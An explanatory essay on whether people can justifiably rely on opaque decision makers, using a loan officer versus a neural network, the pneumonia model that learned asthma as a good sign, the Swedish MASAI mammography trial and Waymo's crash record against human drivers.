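# Relying on decision makers we do not understand, artificial and human

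## What it means to understand a decision, and what it means to rely on one

A decision process is opaque when the people who rely on it cannot follow it from input to output. The neural networks behind most current artificial intelligence are opaque even to the engineers who build them, so critics regularly object to letting such systems decide who gets a loan or who waits in jail for trial. A common reply is that nobody can follow what happens in a banker's or a judge's brain either, so demanding transparency only from machines is a double standard. Both the objection and the reply depend on what it takes to understand a decision, and on how much of that understanding a person needs before acting on it. People on both sides use "understand" to mean several different things.

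A woman applies for a loan to open a bakery. At one bank, a loan officer with twenty years' experience reads her papers, talks with her for half an hour and refuses. When his manager asks why, he can only say that he had a bad feeling about it. At a second bank, a neural network takes in the same papers as a row of numbers and returns a score of 0.31. This bank lends only above 0.5, so it refuses her too. The second bank can print every number in its network. The first bank's manager can't examine the officer's brain that way, but she knows how loan officers learn their trade and roughly what makes people wary of a borrower, and she can keep asking him questions.

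### Why a network is opaque when every number in it can be read

A network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, which small units carry out layer by layer. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. In symbols, a unit that receives x₁ to xₙ passes on

h = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where the w's are the weights, b is a constant, and f is often just "keep the sum if it is positive, otherwise give zero". No programmer chooses the weights. A training program starts from arbitrary ones, compares the resulting scores with what past borrowers did, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, many thousands of times over.

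Suppose that one unit in the bank's network computes max(0, D − 0.4Y), where D is the applicant's debts and Y is her yearly income, both in thousands of dollars. For someone who owes 10 and earns 50, the unit gives 0, and another 10 of income changes nothing. For someone who owes 30 and earns 50, it gives 10, and another 10 of income lowers that to 6. So anyone can read the weight of 0.4, but whether it matters depends on the applicant. This is easy to keep in mind with one unit, but in a real network the outputs of hundreds of such units become the inputs of hundreds more, and the effect of any one weight on the baker's score depends on her inputs and on nearly all the other weights. An auditor could check any single multiplication and still not know why her score was 0.31.

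The physicist Steven Weinberg asked how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in the mountain of tape produced by a computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water. The philosopher Humphreys (2009) quotes him in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, which gives the debate its best-known definition of opacity. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is *essentially* opaque to her if, given the kind of being she is, she could never know them all. Humphreys had in mind scientific simulations, whose computations are so fast and complex that no group of people could in practice reproduce them.

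Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, points out that it is unclear which elements are the relevant ones. If a computation is divided into a few large steps, a scientist can know something about each of them, and the process no longer looks opaque. If it is divided into single additions, there are far too many to know, but it is doubtful that any one of them matters. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek amend the definition to avoid this problem, asking whether anyone could check the whole computation by hand, however it is divided. Beisbart considers even that too narrow and proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise. Beisbart also writes about simulations, but this proposal, unlike a definition based on computational steps, is easy to apply to loan officers.

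*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) uses Anders Søgaard's distinction between two kinds of opacity. Inference opacity is the inability of experts to tell why a finished model gives a particular output for a particular input. The baker would like to know this about the bank's decision. Training opacity is their inability to tell how the training data led to the model's weights. This would trouble a regulator who suspects that the bank's old loans reflected old prejudices. Training opacity is severe because tiny changes in the data, even in the order in which the program processes them, can alter the result.

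Size is only one source of opacity. In 2016 Jenna Burrell, who studies the social side of information technology, identified two others, secrecy and the reader's lack of skill. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) illustrates secrecy with COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Its documentation suggests that an outsider could follow the calculation if the owner released it. Readers who lack the skill to follow a calculation, such as a scoring rule that a bank publishes as program code, need a teacher or an interpreter. Neither disclosure nor teaching helps much when a computation is too large to follow.

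The loan officer can be opaque in all these ways too. He may know that he dislikes the baker's neighbourhood and keep it to himself. He may give a sound account of her cash flow that a new clerk cannot follow. And whatever he tells us, neither he nor anyone else can trace the workings of his brain.

Opacity depends on who is looking, so *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) classifies it by who lacks an explanation. In "shallow" opacity, the applicant does not know why the bank rejected her, but the bank could find out. In "standard" opacity, the bank's analysts do not know either. Müller reserves "deep" opacity for systems that no expert could ever understand, however carefully they were designed. Many public complaints about algorithms concern shallow opacity, which has little to do with neural networks. Any institution that withholds its reasons can produce it with human decision makers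 alone.

### Four levels of understanding

When someone claims to understand a decision maker, human or artificial, the claim may concern any of the following:

1. **Its track record**: how often its past decisions of a given kind turned out right, under stated conditions.
2. **Its pattern of behaviour**: where it fails, and what change in the input would change its output.
3. **Its reasons**: which considerations it acts on.
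4. **Its mechanism**: the internal steps that actually produce the decision.

The order runs from the outside of the decision maker to the inside and is not a ranking. Someone can have any one of these largely without the others.

The officer's manager may have only a ledger. Suppose it shows that 188 of the 200 small food businesses he lent to repaid their loans. That 94 per cent track record doesn't show her what he looks for or what sort of borrower he misjudges. It is also incomplete, since nobody knows how the people he refused would have done. The second bank can keep the same kind of ledger for its network.

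A clerk at the second bank can re-enter the baker's application with different details. Lowering the debt by 4,000 dollars might lift the score above 0.5, while changing the street address might have no effect. A statement of what would have had to differ for the decision to change is a counterfactual explanation. After enough trials, the clerk can predict the score for most applicants without knowing whether high scorers repay. Hatherley and colleagues call this functional understanding and count it as a degree of causal understanding. They cite an experiment by Wang and Yin (2021) in which explanations made users better at predicting how a model's output would change when its input did.

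Researchers can study people in the same way, given enough cases. Cortés, Duchin and Sosyura (2016), in *Clouded Judgment*, used daily changes in local sunshine as a stand-in for the mood of American loan officers. In KNKX's radio report *UW researchers unexpected sunshine leads to more mortgage loan approvals* (2016), Ran Duchin explains that the team left out applicants with excellent credit scores, whom any officer would accept, and looked at marginal ones, who require judgment. Officers approved more of these applicants on unexpectedly sunny days and refused more on unexpectedly cloudy ones. The effects are small. Approval rates rose about half a percentage point under clear skies and fell a little over one point under overcast ones, according to The Truth About Mortgage's *Your mortgage has a better chance of approval on a sunny day*. The effects were larger where officers had more discretion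 and review was less automated. Few loan officers could have told us this about how they behave as a group, yet we still know next to nothing about the mechanism. Cortés and colleagues infer that mood changes officers' tolerance of risk and their subjective judgment, which is informative, but nobody has observed the steps involved.

Now suppose that the officer, pressed further, remembers being bothered that the baker had underestimated her rent. If that is why he refused her, we know his reason, and we may even share it, without knowing how often his refusals are right or how his brain got from the lease to the bad feeling. But we can't take that for granted. His answer is a reason report, which is faithful only when it names the factors that actually produced the decision. People also confabulate, sincerely giving reasons they have made up without noticing.

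This level is hard to apply to the network. We can ask which facts about the applicant the score depends on, and whether rent is among them, but finding that it depends on rent does not settle whether rent is the *reason* for it. Müller holds that expecting an AI system to explain its own reasoning presupposes more moral autonomy than we currently grant such systems. On this view, for now we want the people who use the system to be able to explain the decisions they base on it.

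The second bank's engineers roughly have the mechanism without the rest. They have every step of the calculation, but that doesn't give them a track record, which depends on what borrowers do afterwards. They can compute the score for any applicant, but so can the clerk at the keyboard. The printout becomes much more useful once someone can redescribe it in terms a person can grasp, for example by showing that a certain group of units together registers falling sales. Such a description might warn of a failure before it happens, which a ledger of past loans cannot do. We have neither a printout nor such a description for the officer's brain.

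### Reasons and causes

The sunshine caused some of those approvals but did not justify them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes normative reasons, which a well-informed, impartial observer would see as favouring an action, from motivating reasons, which the person acting takes to favour it and is guided by. That the rent is too high for the bakery's likely sales is a normative reason to refuse the loan. If the officer refuses because he believes this, it is also his motivating reason. If he has misread the lease, it is only a motivating reason. A cloudy sky that tips the decision is neither kind of reason, only a cause. Fatigue seems to be another such cause. A University of Cambridge announcement, published by SciTechDaily as *No! Loan Applications Processed Around Midday Are More Likely to Be Rejected* (2021), reports that tired credit officers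 fall back on refusal around midday, at some cost to their banks.

An applicant who asks why they were rejected usually wants more than the cause. In Müller's example, a person whose credit card application is rejected worries that the bank used a wrong criterion, such as her nationality, and wants a justification in terms of reasons. A complete causal history of the refusal, down to the last multiplication or nerve cell, would not by itself provide one. Hatherley and colleagues concede that post-hoc explanations, which a separate method or the decision maker produces after the decision, have the same limit. Such an explanation may show how a model reached its output without showing whether anyone should accept it. They add that this limit applies to explanations in general.

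A bank can also justify a decision without knowing why it was made. The first bank's lawyer might go through the baker's file after the refusal and find an excellent reason for it that the officer never considered. That reason may satisfy someone who wants to know whether this refusal was right, but it shouldn't satisfy someone who wants to know what the officer will do with the next baker.

### Reliance and trust

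To rely on a decision maker is to act on its output without checking each case. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) surveys the philosophical literature and describes trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", usually something like responsibility, commitment or goodwill. We rely on a doctor's training, and if we trust her, we also expect her to act in our interest. A friend who gives away a secret owes us an apology, but it would be odd to demand one from a light bulb that fails. The philosopher Annette Baier, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust, writes that trusting "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed".

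If the officer refused the baker because his cousin owns the bakery across the street, he has betrayed her and his employer. Durán and Pozzi report that philosophers disagree about who has betrayed whom if the network gives low scores to everyone from her part of town. Many hold that a program has no commitments to break, so one can rely on it but never trust it. Others place the trust in the people who designed the system, or grant the system a minimal kind of agency, enough to bear commitments of its own. A further proposal drops the moral element and equates trust in an AI system with relying on it without monitoring it, which is close to what reliance means here. A bank deciding when to act on a score can ask whether its reliance on the network is well founded before anyone has settled whether it could also trust the network.

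Expectations about motives do not settle that question for human decision makers either. Durán and Pozzi mention Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over twenty years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her, and would not have if they had known this. Most patients of qualified psychiatrists have not checked their psychiatrist's credentials either, and could not judge the treatment themselves.

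### Justified belief without insight

Epistemology, the theory of knowledge and justified belief, offers one influential answer to what entitles people to believe a source whose workings they do not know. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, observes that wishful thinking, hasty generalisation and "mere hunch or guesswork" often produce errors, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce truths. Goldman concludes that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, a view now known as process reliabilism. The process need not be perfect, and Goldman sets no threshold for reliability because our ordinary notion of justification is vague on the point. The believer does not have to know that the process is reliable or be able to defend the belief. For example, someone who learned something from excellent evidence can still be justified in believing it after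 forgetting the evidence. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, describes this as a sharp break with a tradition going back to Descartes, which looked for justification among things the believer can find in their own mind.

Goldman's list includes hunches like the loan officer's only because hunches are so often wrong. If twenty years of dealing with shopkeepers have made this officer's hunches mostly right, then by the same theory his belief that the baker will not repay is justified, and his inability to explain it does not make it any less justified. But whether his hunches are mostly right depends on how one describes the process. "A hunch", "an experienced officer's hunch about a small food business" and "an experienced officer's hunch on a cloudy day" may have three different error rates. Goldman saw this difficulty, which critics now call the generality problem. A description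 narrow enough to cover a single case makes the process either completely reliable or completely unreliable. The network has the same problem. It may be reliable for applicants who resemble the bank's past borrowers and poor for the first bakery in a new suburb, and someone has to decide which description to use.

Another objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) credits to Laurence BonJour, concerns Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against his having such a power. One day he comes to believe that the President is in New York. The process is reliable, yet most people hesitate to call the belief justified. A clerk who obeyed an excellent network without having seen any evidence that it was excellent would be in much the same position. Banks can normally do better, because they can keep a record of the network's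 results. Computational reliabilism, the version of reliabilism that Durán and Formanek worked out for computers, accordingly requires evidence that a system is reliable but not insight into how it works. Doboszewski and Elder point out that people long ago learned to trust the results of scientific instruments such as microscopes without understanding how the instruments worked.

Reliabilism is a theory about belief. If it is right, either bank may be justified in believing that the baker would default, but it does not settle whether the bank also owes her a reason.

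## The pneumonia model that rated asthma as a good sign

In the mid-1990s a group of American doctors, statisticians and computer scientists had to decide whether to rely on an opaque model they had built. They wanted to find out which people with pneumonia could safely be treated at home. Hospital treatment costs far more, and hospitals are dangerous for people with weakened immune systems. They planned to train the model on past cases to estimate a new patient's risk of dying. Doctors would then admit the high-risk patients and send the others home with antibiotics.

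Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, tried eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 hospitals in the late 1980s. Each record contained 46 findings from the start of the hospital stay, such as age, breathing rate, blood chemistry and whether the patient had asthma. The team trained its models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352, about 11 per cent of whom had died. One model was a neural network with eight hidden units and roughly 600 weights, which is tiny by today's standards. Even so, the team counted the difficulty of inspecting what the network had learned as a weakness.

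All eight models did well. For each one, the researchers counted the deaths among the patients with the lowest predicted risk. For seven of the models, at most two patients died in the tenth of the test patients rated safest, a group of about 435 people. The error rates of all eight were within one percentage point of each other. The researchers calculated that it would take about 450,000 patients, on average, to tell any of the other models apart from logistic regression. Logistic regression is a standard statistical method that adds up weighted facts about a patient and turns the total into a probability.

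The network wins more clearly in the version of the story that later became famous. Rich Caruana, a computer scientist who had worked on the project, retold it in 2015 with Lou and other new co-authors in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The paper compares the models by "area under the curve" (AUC), the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On one dataset the network reached 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. On the 14,199 patients the gap was about 0.02.

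The larger gap, 0.86 against 0.77, matches the figures in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which used a second set of 2,287 patients and tried to predict severe complications and intensive care as well as death. Logistic regression had reached 0.83 with half the training data, and the team thought that the regression's way of choosing variables might explain the later drop. A model made of readable rules scored 0.85, which was not significantly worse than the network. Preferring a simpler model did reduce accuracy somewhat, but probably by less than the larger gap suggests.

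A rule-learning program searches the data for readable rules, such as "if the patient is under 23 and has enough oxygen in the blood, predict survival". In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls the program producing the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

The team asked the doctors about it at the next project meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early. When they came in with pneumonia, hospitals usually admitted them at once, often straight to intensive care. This worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The rule was therefore true of patients who had received that care, but a hospital that used it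 to decide whom to send home would have denied new patients with asthma the treatment that had kept earlier ones alive.

The network had trained on the same data, so the team assumed that it had learned the same pattern. They knew of ways to repair it, such as retraining it without asthma patients. But they had found the asthma rule only because it appeared in a different model that people could read, and they had no good way of finding out what else the network had learned. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a possible example. If pregnant women with pneumonia also receive aggressive treatment, a network might rate pregnancy as a sign of safety and recommend treating them at home. The team had been planning a clinical trial, and went forward only with readable models, such as logistic regression. That model had learned the asthma pattern too, but as a single weight, which they could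 set to zero or change from negative to positive.

### How a good score hid the problem

An invented example shows why testing had not exposed the fault. Suppose 10,000 people with pneumonia all went to hospital. Of these, 300 had asthma and went straight to intensive care, where 6 died. A model rated 4,700 of the patients as high-risk, and 940 of them died. It rated the other 5,300, including everyone with asthma, as low-risk, and 56 of them died. The model was therefore right about 98.9 per cent of the patients it would have sent home.

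Suppose a hospital follows the model. Home treatment is just as safe for low-risk people without asthma. But people with asthma no longer get intensive care, and 15 per cent of them die.

| Patients rated low-risk | Number | Deaths in the records, after hospital treatment | Deaths if sent home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without asthma | 5,000 | 50 | 50 |
| With asthma | 300 | 6 | 45 |
| All | 5,300 | 56 | 95 |

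The 39 extra deaths appear nowhere in the test data, even if an analyst looks at people with asthma separately. She would see a death rate of 2 per cent, which agrees with the model's rating. Repairing the model even lowers its score. If an engineer moves all 300 people with asthma to the high-risk group, the AUC on the old records falls from about 0.76 to 0.75, because 294 of them survived. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, observes the same effect in the real data, where a model scores higher on the test set if it rates asthma or heart disease as a good sign.

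Cooper and colleagues had already recognized this gap in general terms in 1997, when they pointed out that their records covered only hospital patients. To draw any conclusion about home treatment, they had to assume that someone with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, an assumption that fails for patients with asthma.

In a 2005 study, Cooper and colleagues examined a threshold at which the network would have sent home 394 of 686 test patients, five of whom had a dire outcome. Doctors had sent home only 280, and five of those also had a dire outcome. The team estimated that following the network could save American emergency departments nearly 1.5 billion dollars a year. But 132 of the network's 394 had actually been treated in hospital, and the team acknowledged in a footnote that nobody knows how they would have fared at home. The network's good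 record therefore depended partly on patients receiving hospital care that they would not receive if the network were used as planned.

### What doctors accept from drugs

Medicine already relies on many treatments that nobody fully understands. The philosopher Alex John London wrote in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and that they prescribe lithium as a mood stabiliser although how it works remains uncertain. He argued that when knowledge of causes is as incomplete as it often is in medicine, explaining a result can matter less than verifying that it is accurate.

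The analogy sets a demanding standard, because a drug trial compares what happens to patients who take the drug with what happens to patients who do not. The pneumonia network had passed no such test. Its predictions had matched the records of patients whom doctors treated in the usual way, but they had not influenced anyone's treatment. Someone who accepts London's argument can therefore agree that the team was right to hold the network back, on the grounds that it lacked a trial rather than an explanation.

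But the team was deciding whether to put the network into a trial, and thought it too risky. Researchers also study drugs in the laboratory, in animals and in small groups of volunteers before starting large trials, and their knowledge of the chemistry helps them guess what harm to look for. The pneumonia team got a similar warning from the readable rule before any patient was at risk.

Another way to limit the risk was to let a model advise doctors but leave every decision to them. In 1997 Cooper and colleagues suggested a trial of this kind, in which randomly chosen doctors would see a model's predictions. A doctor who thinks asthma is dangerous would presumably admit a patient with asthma whatever the model predicted. Cooper and colleagues cite a controlled trial of 1,743 pneumonia patients in which doctors who could see a mortality model's output used fewer hospital resources, with no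 ill effect on the patients. That trial is good evidence for using a model to advise doctors, but much weaker evidence for using one in a busy clinic that simply follows its predictions.

### Would evidence of reliability have caught the rule?

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply computational reliabilism to medicine. They take over four indicators of reliability from Durán and Formanek, and it is possible to apply each of them to the pneumonia network:

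- Verification and validation, which compare a system's results with known solutions and with data. The network did well here, since it predicted deaths accurately among 4,352 patients whom the team had kept out of the training.
- Robustness analysis, which asks whether the results are an accident of how someone built the model. The network did well again. Cooper and colleagues divided the records at random ten more times and trained a new network each time, and the error rates varied by only a few tenths of a percentage point. Every division contained patients whom hospitals had treated in the same way, however.
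- A history of successful or unsuccessful use. The network had none.
- Expert knowledge. The doctors did raise the alarm, but about a rule that a different model had printed.

None of this is a recommendation to use the network, and it does not reveal the asthma pattern unless the experts have something to inspect.

A defender can reply that a model is reliable only at a particular task. The network was reliable at predicting who would die under the care that hospitals then gave, but nobody had shown that it was reliable at choosing who could do without that care. Caruana makes the same distinction. An insurer estimating how much money to set aside for future treatment would be right to use a model that counts asthma as lowering the risk of death, because patients with asthma die less often under existing care. This is the generality problem again, and here it affects patients. I think the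 reply is correct, but it depends on someone noticing that the two tasks differ in a way that matters.

 The 1997 team did notice, and for practical reasons adopted the assumption anyway until a trial could test it.

Durán has since revised the theory in *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, which sorts the indicators into three types: the technical robustness of the algorithm, the scientific practice around it, and its acceptance through debate in wider communities. He uses an example to show why accuracy is not enough. In 2016, the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network to tell criminals from other people by their faces, and it reached an AUC of 0.95 on about 1,850 identity photographs. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained it, its performance fell to chance, which suggests that it had found some real difference between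 the two sets of photographs. Durán argues that they still had no justification for believing, from facial traits, that anyone was a criminal. He notes that Ptolemy's astronomy also made accurate predictions without representing how the planets move.

Durán's theory can reject the face network despite its accuracy, but the pneumonia network is harder to reject. Anyone who hears what the face network is for can object to it at once, whereas predicting pneumonia deaths from age, blood tests and medical history is a reasonable thing to do. The pneumonia network conflicted with medical knowledge in how one of its 46 inputs affected the result, and somebody had to find that out. Durán accepts that no single indicator guarantees reliability, and leaves open how to weigh indicators that conflict. This makes the theory realistic, but also makes it hard to say in advance which systems it would rule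 out.

Another defence from Durán and Jongsma separates believing a result from acting on it. If an algorithm detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby, one doctor might give antibiotics immediately while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects, and both can say that they put safety first. Doctors must still deliberate, because even a reliable prediction is not enough to decide between these choices. In the same way, a doctor could believe that a patient with asthma has a 2 per cent risk and still admit her. But to do that for the right reason, the doctor has to realise that the 2 per cent already includes the benefit of intensive care, which nobody can learn from the number alone.

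The comparison with microscopes also helps the defenders, but only partly. Someone can test a new lens by pointing it at things large enough to see without it. The pneumonia team had no comparable way to check the network, because the 14,199 records contained no patients treated at home.

### Reading a model or probing it

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin draws a stricter conclusion. Durán and Jongsma report that she would exclude black boxes altogether from sensitive fields such as medicine. In 2019 she argued that a separate explanation of an opaque model cannot agree with the model everywhere, because an explanation that did would be the model itself, and that people should use models they can interpret from the start. Durán and Jongsma doubt that the trade-off is worthwhile, and ask whether insisting on interpretable algorithms would defeat the purpose of having AI.

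On the pneumonia data, the price was close to zero. Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a model that adds up one contribution for each finding and a few for pairs of findings:

s = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), with risk of death p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

Here β₀ is a baseline, and each f is a curve or a coloured map that the training program fits to the data. A doctor can see from the temperature curve how much a fever adds. A risk of one in ten corresponds to a total s of about −2.2. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which would raise that risk to about 23 per cent or more. The model has 56 such terms and an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a popular method that produces opaque models. According to Caruana, it is as accurate as the best networks from the 1990s.

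The asthma graph again showed asthma lowering the predicted risk, and an expert could erase or redraw it. Other graphs showed that chest pain and chronic lung disease also lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana later added heart disease to the list. The old rule-learning program had produced no such rules about chest pain or heart disease. Caruana suspects that earlier and more aggressive care explains these patterns too, and believes that the old network had also learned them. If so, the team was right to worry that the network had faults they had not found.

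Even a readable model can be hard to interpret. The predicted risk jumps at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may explain the first jump and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, but they concede that the jump at 86 may be an artefact. An expert who smoothed it out could be removing an error or a real effect. The curves also reflect correlations, so some of them would change if the team added or removed other findings. Larger models are also harder to read. When the same researchers predicted which patients would soon return to hospital, they had nearly 4,000 facts about each person. Rather than go through the whole model, they examined the six largest contributions for each of three patients.

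Hatherley and colleagues defended post-hoc explanations in 2025 against critics who share Rudin's worry. They grant that such explanations only approximate what an opaque system does, but argue that an approximation can still improve clinicians' functional understanding, make a clinician and a system more accurate together, and help clinicians justify decisions they make with it. The pneumonia network supports their argument. A researcher could have taken the test records, changed "no asthma" to "asthma" in each, and checked whether the predicted risk fell. Repeating this for all 46 findings would not have required understanding the network's weights, and would very probably have exposed the problems with asthma, chest pain and heart disease together. The test could miss a pattern that appears only when several findings combine, and a doctor would still have to recognise the result as dangerous.

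Durán and Jongsma object that a program that explains an opaque algorithm is usually opaque itself, so people who rely on its heatmaps or decision trees still depend on something they don't understand. This is a good objection to a picture that claims to represent a network's inner workings. It is a much weaker objection to changing one entry and running the network again, because the result is the network's own output. Caruana warns, however, that removing variables such as asthma does not fix the model, presumably because it would still learn part of the same pattern from wheezing and other findings.

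### A randomised trial in Swedish breast screening

A mammogram has no separate entries, like the one for asthma, that a researcher could switch on and off, and software that reads such images is hard to understand by any of these methods. Swedish researchers have still tested one such system in the way London's analogy requires. In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read each woman's X-ray images. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

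*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women, half to this procedure and half to standard double reading. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, the failures that matter most to a woman who has been told her screening was clear. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that were diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

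There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the new procedure if its rate was at most 20 per cent higher than that of standard screening. The data are compatible with a rate anywhere from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher, so the procedure passed, but the trial does not show that it reduces interval cancers. The trial does show higher sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, at 80.5 per cent with AI support against 73.8 per cent without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5 per cent in both groups. Radiologists also had fewer images to read with AI support.

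An earlier analysis alone would have left the matter open. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports interim figures for the first 80,033 women, with 6.1 cancers detected per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without. Finding more cancers at screening is not obviously a benefit, since some of them might never have caused harm. Counting the interval cancers required waiting for some time after the women were screened.

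Testing the software on old mammograms can show how well its scores match diagnoses that doctors have already made, but not what happens once radiologists know the scores and one reader replaces two. A radiologist might be less careful after seeing a low score, for instance. In MASAI, chance decided which procedure each woman received, so the two groups were alike in other respects and the researchers could attribute a difference in outcome to the procedure. In the pneumonia case, a trial would have sent some people with asthma home and counted the resulting deaths, which the old records could not contain. MASAI justifies relying on a procedure in which a radiologist looked at every examination, but provides much less evidence about software working alone.

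A trial can also miss harm to a small group. If 10,000 patients like those in the invented hospital received usual care and 10,000 others followed the model, 996 would die in the first group and 1,035 in the second, an increase of 4 per cent. The model would probably pass a trial of that size with MASAI's margin of 20 per cent. Only a separate count for asthma, 6 deaths against 45, would reveal the harm, and even rarer failures take far more cases to detect. Gommers and colleagues did look at subgroups. The gain in sensitivity was consistent across ages and levels of breast density, and held for invasive cancers but not for cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue.

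The drug analogy is also weak here because companies keep updating software, whereas a tablet of aspirin has the same ingredient years after its trial. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares it with version 2.1 on past examinations. The newer version gave the top score of 10 to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1 per cent for the older one, while the share of interval cancers with that score stayed at about 45 per cent. This looks like an improvement, but in the trial, images that scored 10 went to two radiologists, so a hospital that installs the new version is following a somewhat different procedure from the one the Swedish researchers tested.

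England is now running a larger trial. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* announces that nearly 700,000 women will take part over three years, at 30 sites across the UK. Two specialists currently check each examination, and the trial will test whether one specialist assisted by software is enough for most women.

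## Driverless cars and the length of a track record

The Swedish researchers randomly assigned how radiologists screened each woman, but nobody has run such a trial for driverless cars. The case for relying on them comes mostly from counting crashes and miles. The longest record belongs to Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs taxis in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. The cars use neural networks for much of their interpretation of sensor data and their choice of what to do, so their decisions are opaque to both passengers and engineers. Passengers rely on the cars' record on earlier trips, and the rarer the failure they fear, the more miles that record needs to cover.

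### What a clean record can show

Suppose that a car has the same chance p of failing on every mile, and that what happens on one mile has no effect on the others. Its chance of getting through n miles without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate makes a long clean record unlikely, so we can ask which rate would make it only 5 per cent likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

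p ≈ 3/n.

If a car drives n miles without a failure, statisticians can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below 3/n per mile, because any higher rate would produce such a record less than 5 per cent of the time. After 300 clean miles, for example, that bound is one failure in 100 miles. The true rate may be far lower, since a car that fails once in 1,000 miles would get through 300 miles without trouble about three times in four.

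Because deaths are rare, the same rule requires a very long distance. The United States had 1.10 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2025, according to *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, an announcement by NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. To show that it does no worse, a driverless car would have to travel 3 ÷ (1.10 / 100 million), or about 273 million miles, without a death. In *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026), NHTSA projects a lower rate of 0.99 for the first three months of 2026, which would raise the distance to about 303 million miles.

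In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock used this kind of calculation to argue that test-driving alone could not establish that driverless cars were safe before companies released them. They estimated that the cars would have to be driven hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, which would have taken the fleets of the time tens or even hundreds of years. More ambitious claims require the larger distances. Measuring a death rate to within 20 per cent, for instance, takes about 96 deaths, because the percentage uncertainty in a count is inversely proportional to the square root of the count. At the death rate for human drivers, that many deaths would take about 8.7 billion miles of driving.

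The fleets have since grown. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) notes that Waymo had reported 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025. The reported total reached 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. At that pace, about 200 million miles a year, Waymo would cover 273 million miles in 16 months and 8.7 billion in 43 years.

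### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo publishes crash counts for those 271.3 million miles, which its cars drove in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company estimates that average human drivers would have had about 58 crashes causing a serious injury or death over the same distance in the same places. Its cars had three, or 95 per cent fewer. They also had 82 per cent fewer crashes with any reported injury and 82 per cent fewer crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle. The counts include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

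The gap varies with the type of crash. The following figures are for crashes with any reported injury:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
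| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 |

Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Usually another driver hits the Waymo, and its software has limited ability to prevent that.

The human crash rates depend on how Waymo calculated them. Its researchers used police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the same counties, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. About a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so the researchers raised the human injury rate to compensate. They made no such correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably favours the human drivers. Waymo chose these methods and wants permission to expand, but peer-reviewed journals have published the methods and anyone can download the data.

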